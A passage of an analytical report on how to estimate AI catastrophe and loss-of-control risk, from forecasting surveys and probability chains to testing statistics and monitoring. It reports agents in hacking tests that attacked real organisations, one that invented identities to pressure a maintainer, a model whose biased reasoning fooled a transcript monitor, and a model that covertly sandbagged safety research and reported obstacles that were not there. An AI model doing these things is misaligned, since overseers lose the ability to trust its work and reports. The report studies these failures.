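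In May and June 2026, FRI asked the panel about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers by 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| Progress until 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
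|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Splitting the question this way helps because it separates disagreement about progress from disagreement about danger. But a policy that refers to a single probability would still require someone to estimate how likely each scenario is. If the scenarios were equally likely, the probability would be 6% by 2100.

These figures also differ from the probability of losing control to a misaligned system. They include cases where people use AI to kill, which biases them upward, and leave out a permanent loss of control that most people survive, which biases them downward. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

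Even careful surveys can contain simple reporting errors. In an early question, FRI asked the panel, in effect, what share of panellists would later pick a given scenario as the best description of AI progress, but it first reported the answers as if they were the probability of that scenario. Readers noticed the error and FRI corrected its report, according to the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*.

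AI systems now make such forecasts too. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. Its AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. These estimates are close to the human experts' range, but this agreement is weak evidence because the AI forecasters have probably read the experts' published estimates.

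### What Hubinger and Christiano said in 2026

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he and others there believed AI could kill all humans, and that he personally put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reports that he posted this the same week another Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned, warning that AI's builders believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

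The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) soon combined the two statements, attributing a forecast of more than 10% by 2030 to a "whistleblower" at Anthropic. But Hubinger gave the 10% figure for the decade ending in 2036, and Coxon warned about the end of this decade without giving a probability. If the risk is constant, 10% over ten years is about 1% per year, while 10% by 2030 is about 2.5% per year. The newspaper's version could therefore cross a yearly risk threshold that Hubinger's estimate would not.

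Paul Christiano's estimates are more precise about time. Christiano helped invent a standard method of training chatbots from human feedback and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. He joined OpenAI's nonprofit board and its Safety and Security Committee in September. In a footnote to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He added that the numbers were his subjective beliefs and that he had no model that could produce precise or stable estimates.

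Ten weeks later, the headline figure was higher. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Christiano as saying the risk of an AI takeover over the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. He also thought the risk would be significantly above 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions. In lectures published in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he put the risk at roughly even odds if developers built AI as fast as they could.

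It is hard to tell how far his estimate moved. In relative terms, a 4% risk is already more like 10% than 1%, since 10% is 2.5 times as large as 4%, while 4% is four times as large as 1%. "Takeover" and "loss of control" may also mean slightly different things. This vagueness is usually harmless, but a policy with a 5% cut-off would treat the two statements very differently.

Hubinger and Christiano know more about current models than almost anyone in the 2022 tournament did, and they have seen four more years of progress, which is a good reason to take them seriously. But people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to go into AI safety, and neither of them has published a calculation that others could check. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, told The Irish Times that such warnings might partly be a marketing strategy for some people. That seems a poor explanation of Hubinger's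 statement, because he also complained that his employer had no plan for alignment, according to *We're all going to die?*, an essay on AI and international relations.

### Carlsmith's chain of probabilities

Splitting a catastrophe into steps makes an estimate of its probability easier to criticise. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would affect their goals. He then estimated the probability of six steps by 2070, each assuming the earlier ones had happened. The last two columns show the results if every estimate shifts by ten percentage points, capped at 100%.

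| Step | Carlsmith | Ten points lower | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
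| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 100% |
| **All six steps** | **5.1%** | **1.6%** | **12.7%** |

Few people could defend choosing 40% over 30% or 50% for the third step, yet shifts of this size across all the steps can change the total by a factor of eight. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. A reader who thinks recent progress has settled the first two steps would set both to 100%, which alone raises the total from 5.1% to 9.9%.

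The method may also be biased. People rarely assign a step 98% or 99%, so adding steps tends to lower the final estimate even when those steps are almost inevitable. A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same disaster, which lowers the estimate further. But a chain included in a survey's background reading can push estimates up by anchoring respondents' answers. Some participants in FRI's tournament reused Carlsmith's steps with their own numbers, so their forecasts were not fully independent of his.

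The result also depends on how one combines different people's chains of probabilities. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates let each step's probability vary over a wide range and reached a best estimate of 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. He argued that ordinary averages mislead here because a few very high estimates dominate them. Commenters on *Dissolving AI Risk*, a forum discussion of the essay, disagreed about which average to use.

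The choice of average makes a large difference. The 20% and 0.12% from FRI's two groups have an ordinary average of about 10% and a geometric mean (the square root of their product) of about 1.5%. If each group is equally likely to be right, the probability of catastrophe is the ordinary average, which is the number the break-even rule needs. The geometric mean is more suitable if both groups are making noisy guesses at one true value and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Nobody knows which of these describes the situation better.

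### The bowtie study

In June 2026, a risk assessment applied methods from the process industries to loss of control. Its "bowtie" diagram has loss of control in the middle. The left side shows six threats that could cause it, each separated from it by two or three barriers. The right side shows six consequences, from the collapse of infrastructure to human extinction, and further barriers that could limit the damage.

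The risk from each threat is its starting probability multiplied by the chance that every barrier fails. For deceptive AI systems that hide their goals, the modellers chose these values:

1. The threat arises by 2070 with a probability of 20%.
2. Training the system to accept correction fails 60% of the time.
3. Monitoring and inspection of the system's internal workings fail 50% of the time.
4. Alignment methods designed for more capable systems fail 45% of the time.
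5. The risk from this threat is therefore 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.45, or 2.7%.

Adding the probabilities of the six threats gives about 12.4%. The modellers then gave each input a low, a likely and a high value. They ran a simulation 1,000 times, drawing every input at random within its range. The median probability of losing control by 2070 was 12.8%, and 90% of the runs fell between 11.3% and 14.4%.

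That interval is much narrower than the evidence justifies. The simulation drew every input independently, so values that were too low usually offset values that were too high. The total would be about 4% if every input were at its low value and about 30% if every input were at its high value. Even changing only the starting probabilities of the threats moved the result from 8.2% to 17.9% in the modellers' own sensitivity test.

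Errors in the inputs are probably correlated, because someone who underestimates one kind of deception is likely to underestimate others. The barriers may also fail together, because a system that can fool its monitors may have fooled its trainers too. If the three barriers against deception always failed together, deception alone could account for up to 9% of the risk, instead of 2.7%.

The inputs are the weakest part of the model. The modellers took them from earlier writing about AI risk, including Carlsmith's paper and surveys of researchers, and noted that they had inferred the values for many of the barriers without a direct source. For example, they based the 60% failure rate for containment partly on role-playing games in which one person pretended to be an AI and tried to persuade another to let it out. The agreement they report between their result and expert estimates is largely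 circular, because the inputs draw on those same estimates.

The study's more reassuring result, an expected severity of only 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10 *if* people lose control, is also flawed. The study's formula has already multiplied each consequence by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Dividing that out gives a severity of about 14, which is off the scale because the formula also adds the six consequences together as if they were separate events. The 1.85 is therefore not a useful measure of how bad a loss of control would be. Finally, about a fifth of the 12.4% comes from people who deliberately misuse AI, which is not misalignment.

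The diagram is still useful because it shows which barriers people are counting on. It also made it possible to find these errors, which would be invisible in a bare statement that the risk is 13%.

### A method built for cyberattacks

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, take more care over where their inputs come from. They work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, and they developed their method on cybercrime. It has six steps:

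1. Choose representative scenarios, such as a particular kind of attacker using ransomware against small companies.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that every stage of the attack succeeds, and the damage.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose measurable indicators of what AI adds, such as scores on a hacking benchmark.
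5. Ask experts how much each score would change the quantities in step 2.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation, which might conclude that there is a given chance of more than $1 billion in yearly damage.

The experts answer alone, discuss their reasons and then answer again. They answer narrow questions, such as how likely a given attacker is to get past a given defence using a model that can solve tasks of a given difficulty. SaferAI's modellers found that experts could reason about such questions more easily than about total risk.

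Murray and colleagues want the method to extend to loss of control but expect that other areas may need adaptations. Misalignment would require drastic ones. Step 2 starts with a number of attackers, whereas a misaligned system would itself be the attacker. Copies of the same model share the same flaws, so a million copies are not a million independent attempts. Step 3 gives no useful starting point, because there are no rogue AI systems without AI. In step 4, a benchmark score would measure what a model can do but not what it would choose to do.

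Cybersecurity specialists also have a detailed catalogue of hackers' techniques, based on many real attacks. For AI agents, modellers have one documented sequence from the Hugging Face incident, which isn't enough to estimate how often each stage succeeds. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that even for harms such as cybercrime, there is little data to check the results against. SaferAI's modellers have since said they are taking a much more qualitative approach to loss of control.

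A safety researcher who commented on the method doubted that narrow questions help much. He argued that if experts agree on every small step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about the model that connects the steps, and the calculation hides that disagreement. The modellers replied that experts who estimate the total directly may be imagining different scenarios. Both points seem right, and the modellers hope to collect and compare both kinds of estimate. The researcher's point probably matters more for misalignment, because the main dispute is about which steps belong in the model.

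### Why very small estimates are especially doubtful

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined a general problem with tiny probabilities in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They were interested in cases such as particle colliders, where physicists had argued that the risk of destroying the Earth was negligible. An argument like this gives the probability of disaster only if the argument is sound. The overall probability is

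P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

where *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound. The vertical bar means "given that".

Suppose a developer argues that the yearly risk of losing control of its model is one in a million. Reviewers think there is a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that the risk would be one in 1,000 if it did. The first part of the formula comes to about one in a million, and the second to 0.01 × 0.001, or ten in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, of which ten come from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Calculating the developer's figure in more detail would do little to lower this total. The developer would have to make the argument more reliable, for instance by letting outsiders look for flaws in it.

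The same reasoning weakens the lowest forecasts from FRI's tournament. The superforecasters put the probability of extinction by 2030 at one in a million, and the experts at 200 in a million. A superforecaster who gave the experts a 1% chance of being right would have to triple the estimate to three in a million.

Large estimates are much less sensitive to the chance that the reasoning behind them is wrong. Suppose someone estimates a 10% risk but sees a 30% chance that their reasoning is wrong, in which case they think the risk would be 1%. The overall risk is then 7.3%, which would probably lead to the same decision. So showing that a model is almost perfectly safe takes far stronger evidence than showing that it might be dangerous.

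The formula requires an estimate of the risk if the argument is flawed, and there may be no good way to make one. A sceptic could also use the formula to justify worrying about almost anything, since no argument is certain to be sound.

### The case against using these numbers

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has warned about AI since 2023, called a 10% probability of doom "not unreasonable" in a BBC interview that Harford quotes, but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a new edition of a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue that governments should not base decisions on such estimates, because a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways and none of them works for extinction from AI.

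One way to estimate the probability of losing control is to count similar events in the past. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, which form a "reference class". The estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers the insurer includes, which is accurate enough for setting prices. For AI, forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether people can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it.

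Another way to estimate a probability is to calculate it from a theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts. But no theory predicts what goals an AI system will end up with or what it will do with them.

That leaves personal judgement, which people can trust if the forecaster has a good record. But a record on ordinary questions may not carry over to very rare events, and records on rare events take too long to build up. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 independent disasters a 1% chance and none happens. That would happen 37% of the time if every forecast were exactly right, so it is only weak evidence against the forecaster. The same outcome would also be unsurprising if the true chance of each disaster were 0.01%.

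Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is about political legitimacy as well as accuracy. They believe a democratic state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government has to explain its reasons, especially when a policy burdens some people much more than others, and a forecaster's estimate of 10% isn't an explanation. They have no such objection to a company using forecasts for its own decisions. On this view, a developer could suspend its own model on the basis of a rough estimate, but a government would need better grounds to order every developer to stop.

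A 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal goes further and calls misalignment itself an incoherent idea. Its two authors have spent much of their careers criticising predictions of environmental catastrophe. They observe that people call a model misaligned both when it follows instructions, such as to make a bioweapon, and when it disobeys them. They add that humanity has no single set of interests for a model to be aligned with. They also see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards, and would rather study how people might misuse AI.

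The first criticism applies when "misalignment" is used loosely. It has less force if misalignment means acting on goals that the *developers* would reject. A model that helps a terrorist on request is then a case of misuse, and nobody has to decide what humanity as a whole wants. The criticism about evidence is partly right. A released model took part in the Hugging Face incident, but without some of its usual safeguards. A threshold for misalignment also has to cover models inside AI companies, which may lack such safeguards, so evidence about commercial products covers only part of the risk.

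The essay is more persuasive when it recommends examining the paths to disaster and the assumptions behind precise-looking numbers. The bowtie study illustrates why this is necessary.

### What the estimates can still do

Anyone deciding whether to act on a risk makes a judgment about its probability, even without stating an estimate. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) argues that people who make a decision are "implicitly forecasting what's likely to happen". In the earlier extinction example, a $1 trillion halt broke even at a probability of 0.025%, so a government that accepted those figures and still rejected the halt would be assuming that the probability was lower. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that assigning probabilities even to rare and unique events can be useful for policy.

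Uncertainty about the risk also affects arguments against restrictive policies. The original essay at AI Snake Oil claimed that such policies were unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. In the comments, Aryeh Englander asked how anyone could be confident about that if nobody can estimate the risk. He agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that governments should adopt policies that suit a range of possible estimates. Choosing policies this way still uses the estimates, but relies on them less than acting on a single number would.

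A range of estimates can rule out some options. If the risk is spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, the superforecasters' estimate of extinction is about one in 20,000 per year, and the experts' is about one in 2,600. Only the experts' figure exceeds Britain's nuclear limit of one in 10,000, but the superforecasters' is still about 50 times the level that counts as "broadly acceptable". By this standard, both groups' estimates rule out doing nothing, though they don't show whether to halt anything.

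A contribution to cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's newsletter recommends starting from the decision for this reason. An analyst would first work out the probability at which a particular choice changes, then ask whether the risk is above or below it. This is often easier than estimating the risk itself. Someone who can't decide whether the risk is 2% or 20% can still say that it is above a threshold of 0.025%.

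Even a poor model can improve over time. US regulators published the first full probabilistic study of nuclear reactor accidents in 1975. It drew heavy criticism, and they partly withdrew their support for it in 1979. But it had found that a series of minor faults was more likely to cause an accident than the dramatic failures regulators had concentrated on, and the Three Mile Island accident began with such minor faults in 1979. This precedent is encouraging for models of AI risk, though reactor engineers had the advantage of being able to test pumps and valves one by one.

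Finally, short-range forecasts can be checked against events. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 questions from FRI's 2022 tournament were known. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that superforecasters underestimated it more. More recent forecasts have been better. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecasts for 2025 were accurate or fairly close on four tests of AI ability and about 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, which measured hacking.

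These scores cannot show which estimate of extinction risk is right, since two groups with equal accuracy gave estimates that differed by a factor of eight. But they suggest that the 2022 estimates were too low by the forecasters' own reasoning. Superforecasters said they would raise their estimates if AI became as capable as humans by 2070, and AI has since advanced faster than they expected.

Forecasters can also predict smaller harms. In the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Harford thinks smaller losses might reveal something about larger ones, but that depends on the cause. FRI found that forecasters mostly expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors in critical infrastructure. A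 power cut caused by a faulty AI system would be little evidence of whether models seek power.

More useful questions would be directly about control, such as how many developers will report next year that their agents broke into another company's systems. AI forecasters could answer thousands of these cheaply, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. But a crisis response depends on how much the risk would fall if someone shut the system down, which is a conditional question. In FRI's tests about a year earlier, AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

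## What can tests and monitoring show about rare or hidden misbehaviour?

Developers can run a model many times and count how often it misbehaves. If the tests resemble real use and the model acts the same way in both, developers can use standard statistics to put an upper limit on the failure rate, even when they saw no misbehaviour. For misalignment, those two conditions often don't hold. Models end up in situations that nobody tested, and some can distinguish a test from real use.

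### How many clean tests are enough?

If a model misbehaves in a share *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all go well is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To be 95% confident that *p* is below some limit, a tester needs enough runs without misbehaviour that a model at the limit would get through them all only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 for *p* gives a limit of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

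If a model shows no failures in *n* independent test runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. A clean record of 1,000 runs therefore supports a rate below 0.3%, and supporting a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million runs. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester would then need about 4.7 million runs in total to support the one-in-a-million rate. These limits assume that the tester recognises every failure. If graders notice only half of them, the limit for a clean record doubles to about 6/*n*.

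Aviation engineers ran into this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered software that must fail no more than about once in a billion hours. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this with one copy would take 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, of running without failure. A common workaround is for separate teams to write versions of the same program, so that the others can outvote a faulty one. But this makes the system reliable enough only if the versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argued that testing couldn't verify that either.

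Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Someone who knows nothing else about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it only about a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. Much greater confidence requires strong evidence from before the test began.

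AI developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once. If each run takes 10 hours, 3 million runs add up to about 3,400 years of work, but 10,000 copies could finish them in about four months. A limit of one in a million per run is therefore just about testable. However, the developer may well have retrained the model by then, and the retrained version could have new faults.

Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that models in public use answer billions of queries a day, while test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands. At one failure per million queries, a billion queries would produce about 1,000 failures.

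### Predicting failures from near misses

Counting only failures wastes information. A model might refuse a dangerous request 99 times and comply on the hundredth, and a tester who asks once would probably just record a refusal. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, instead measured each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They used the riskiest queries in a small sample to predict the riskiest in a much larger one:

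1. Take up to 1,000 queries and estimate the elicitation probability of each, either by sampling many answers or by reading off how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful answer.
2. Keep the ten highest values.
3. Convert each probability *P* to a score, −log(−log *P*). Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that the highest scores will rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries.
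4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in real use.

The result is a power law, −log *Q*(*n*) = *c* × *n*<sup>−*k*</sup>, where *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that one query in *n* reaches, and the line determines *c* and *k*. Suppose one query in 100 reaches 0.034% and one in 1,000 reaches 1.8%. Written as fractions of 1, the second probability is the square root of the first, and under this law each further tenfold increase in *n* takes the square root again. The forecast is therefore about 13.5% for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and 37% for the riskiest of 100,000. Asking each of the first 1,000 queries once would probably have produced no failures.

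Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the settings they tested. The forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from typical queries.

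They also tried the method on misaligned choices. They gave a model 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a health or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by an average of five percentage points. The error rose to 14 points when no instructions in the sample had made the bad answer the more likely one, which is when a developer would need a forecast.

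This is good evidence that some rare failures give advance warning. But a multiple-choice answer may not reflect what an agent would do over many hours, and the largest forecasts covered only about 1,000 times as many queries as the sample. The method also assumes that queries in real use come from the same distribution as those in the test, and it needs some sampled queries to come close to causing the failure. If a model misbehaves only under a condition that no sampled query contains, the ten riskiest queries may show no trace of it.

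### Ten runs in 122, and six in 141,006

Two organisations have published counts of serious misbehaviour. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models in July 2026. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to press a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

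In the same month, the Hugging Face incident prompted Anthropic to search its own hacking tests for similar behaviour. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open.

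The table gives the rates with 95% intervals, calculated as if all the runs were independent.

| What testers counted | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, all models | 10 of 122 runs | 8.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |
| AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 runs | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| AISI, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 runs | 2.9% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Anthropic, incidents | 3 in 141,006 runs | 2.1 per 100,000 | 0.4 to 6.2 per 100,000 |
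| Anthropic, runs with a break-in | 6 of 141,006 runs | 4.3 per 100,000 | 1.6 to 9.3 per 100,000 |

The other five models in AISI's exercise showed no misbehaviour in 44 runs. By the 3/*n* rule, that supports only an average rate below about 7%, so it doesn't show that they were safer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

All the intervals are probably too narrow because the runs were not independent. Some of AISI's agents found and reused accounts and files that earlier agents had left online. In Anthropic's tests, four of the six runs attacked the same company, whose name resembled the fictional target's.

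AISI's overall rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's rate per run. Much of this gap is probably because AISI gave every agent internet access and counted failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins and included every run that might have had access in its total.

The measured rate depends heavily on which runs are included in the total. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, and a seventh run, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as serious. Seven runs in 481 million is about 1.5 per 100 million, roughly 2,900 times lower than the July figure, even though the number of known break-ins had risen. The most informative total would be the number of runs in which a model had an open route to the internet and could not solve its task as intended, but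 Anthropic has not published it.

Neither rate applies to ordinary use, because the testers had asked the models to hack, removed the usual safeguards and, in some runs, set tasks that were impossible or appeared to be. The rate for ordinary use would be how often such a situation arises, multiplied by how often the model then misbehaves and by how often the safeguards fail to stop it.

Suppose a situation that can trigger misbehaviour arises in one session in 100,000, the model misbehaves in 10% of those sessions, and the safeguards miss 5% of the misbehaviour. Harm would then occur in one session in 20 million. If the situation arose in one session in 1,000, harm would occur in one in 200,000. Tests give a rough idea of how often the model misbehaves when the situation arises, but Anthropic says it does not know how often the situation arises in deployment.

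But a threshold that covers models inside AI companies and testing institutes has to count these runs directly. The agents acted against real organisations, so the tests themselves created risk.

### Situations that nobody had tested

Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of this behaviour. The company had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that could not be solved within the permitted scope. The runs also lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each, and Anthropic is now extending its tests to cover thousands of turns. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that OpenAI's existing tests had also missed. The company paused access while it built better tests.

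Small changes in a situation can greatly change how a model behaves. Anthropic's researchers replayed parts of the worst incident, in which Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and inserted a reminder to leave alone any system that the task didn't name. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. A test that used only the first arrangement would have greatly overstated the model's obedience.

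A single good outcome can also mislead. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that its newest model, an internal research model, had recognised that its target was real and stopped. When researchers later reran the transcript from that point, the same model stopped in only about 5% of cases, so the original outcome may have been luck.

Two tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible hacking tasks and checked whether they attacked anything outside the permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. In AISI's own simulations, where models could attack the makers of outside software, Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Astra's rate fell substantially when AISI stated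 that anything not listed was out of scope. So it is hard to say which model is safer, let alone give either a single rate of misbehaviour.

Training a model on cases that closely resemble its tests can raise its scores without making it safer in other situations. Anthropic now trains models to accept failure on impossible tasks and also tests them on such tasks. Its newest models do better on a separate test that was kept out of training. This is some evidence of broader improvement, although the test scenarios are still related to those used in training.

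Tests can also be too insensitive to guide a choice between models. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them on tasks designed to teach it appropriate limits. The version trained without these tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that leaving out the tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour.

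### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is an especially serious problem because it can affect every test at once. According to Transformer, an AI news site, GPT-6 Astra mentioned that it might be in a test far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Astra also writes down less of its reasoning, so the true rate of awareness may be higher still. Apollo Research, which had early access to the model, concluded that this made its own tests considerably less useful. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a newsletter post by thezvi, reports that OpenAI found even more signs of awareness in the next version in November.

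In the Mythos 5 incident, the model treated the real internet as a simulation. This is the opposite of the mistake people usually worry about, which is that a model will behave well during tests and badly afterwards. The model's written reasoning clearly identified new evidence as a sign of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. Yet when researchers showed fresh copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning", meaning that the model interpreted evidence selectively in a way that justified carrying on.

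Evaluation awareness can therefore also make a model look worse in tests than it would be in reality. When Anthropic recreated the exercise in a simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake, and this time the environment was fake. Anthropic warns that this makes the true rates uncertain.

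A model that misbehaves only when it thinks nothing is real is not necessarily safe, because Mythos 5 thought this while it was attacking real systems. Stronger evidence that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not clearly change what it did. It mostly stopped only when researchers inserted an unambiguous statement that it was on the live internet.

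### What the monitors missed

Monitoring avoids some of these problems because it covers what models do in real use. But monitors can miss things too. Anthropic checked how three of its systems would have handled the first three incidents:

| System | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter against hacking | Flags over 40% of turns | Flags over 40% of turns | Flags over 40% of turns |
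| Filter against dangerous actions by coding agents | Blocks 66% of actions | Blocks 7% | Blocks 55% |
| Later review of transcripts | Flags about 1% of actions and probably misses the incident | Catches the incident, but only because the model described the harm | Flags about 50% of actions during the attack |

The review system missed the worst incident because it accepted Mythos 5's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the system flagged about 50% of the actions. Access to a model's reasoning can therefore make a monitor less accurate if that reasoning is biased. Anthropic also built new monitors that stop a run in progress, and these reliably caught the behaviour. This is promising, but Anthropic designed the monitors after the incidents to detect this kind of behaviour.

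The hacking filter, the most sensitive monitor, would have stopped all three incidents. Anthropic does not use it in hacking tests, where the models did the most damage, because it would constantly interrupt legitimate work.

Alerts can also fall either because a model misbehaves less or because monitors catch less of its misbehaviour. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is less likely to write incriminating things in its reasoning. If that halved the share of misbehaviour that monitors caught, flags would halve even if Astra behaved no better. The flags alone therefore can't establish an improvement, though it may well be real, because OpenAI has other evidence that Astra respects limits more reliably.

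OpenAI's monitors also missed a less visible kind of misbehaviour. In August, its researchers noticed that Astra was adding unnecessary steps to safety research, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist. One project made no progress for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model. OpenAI's November report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, adds that most of these sessions contained no obvious decision to underperform.

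To measure the effect, OpenAI gave Astra pairs of coding tasks that differed only in names, comments and documentation, which made one version look like safety research and the other like capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

OpenAI then removed different kinds of run to see what explained the six-point difference. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a report from a Chinese technology site, gives the results:

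| Runs that OpenAI left out | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 6 percentage points |
| Open refusals | 5 points |
| Also those whose reasoning stated a decision to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also those whose reasoning expressed any ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

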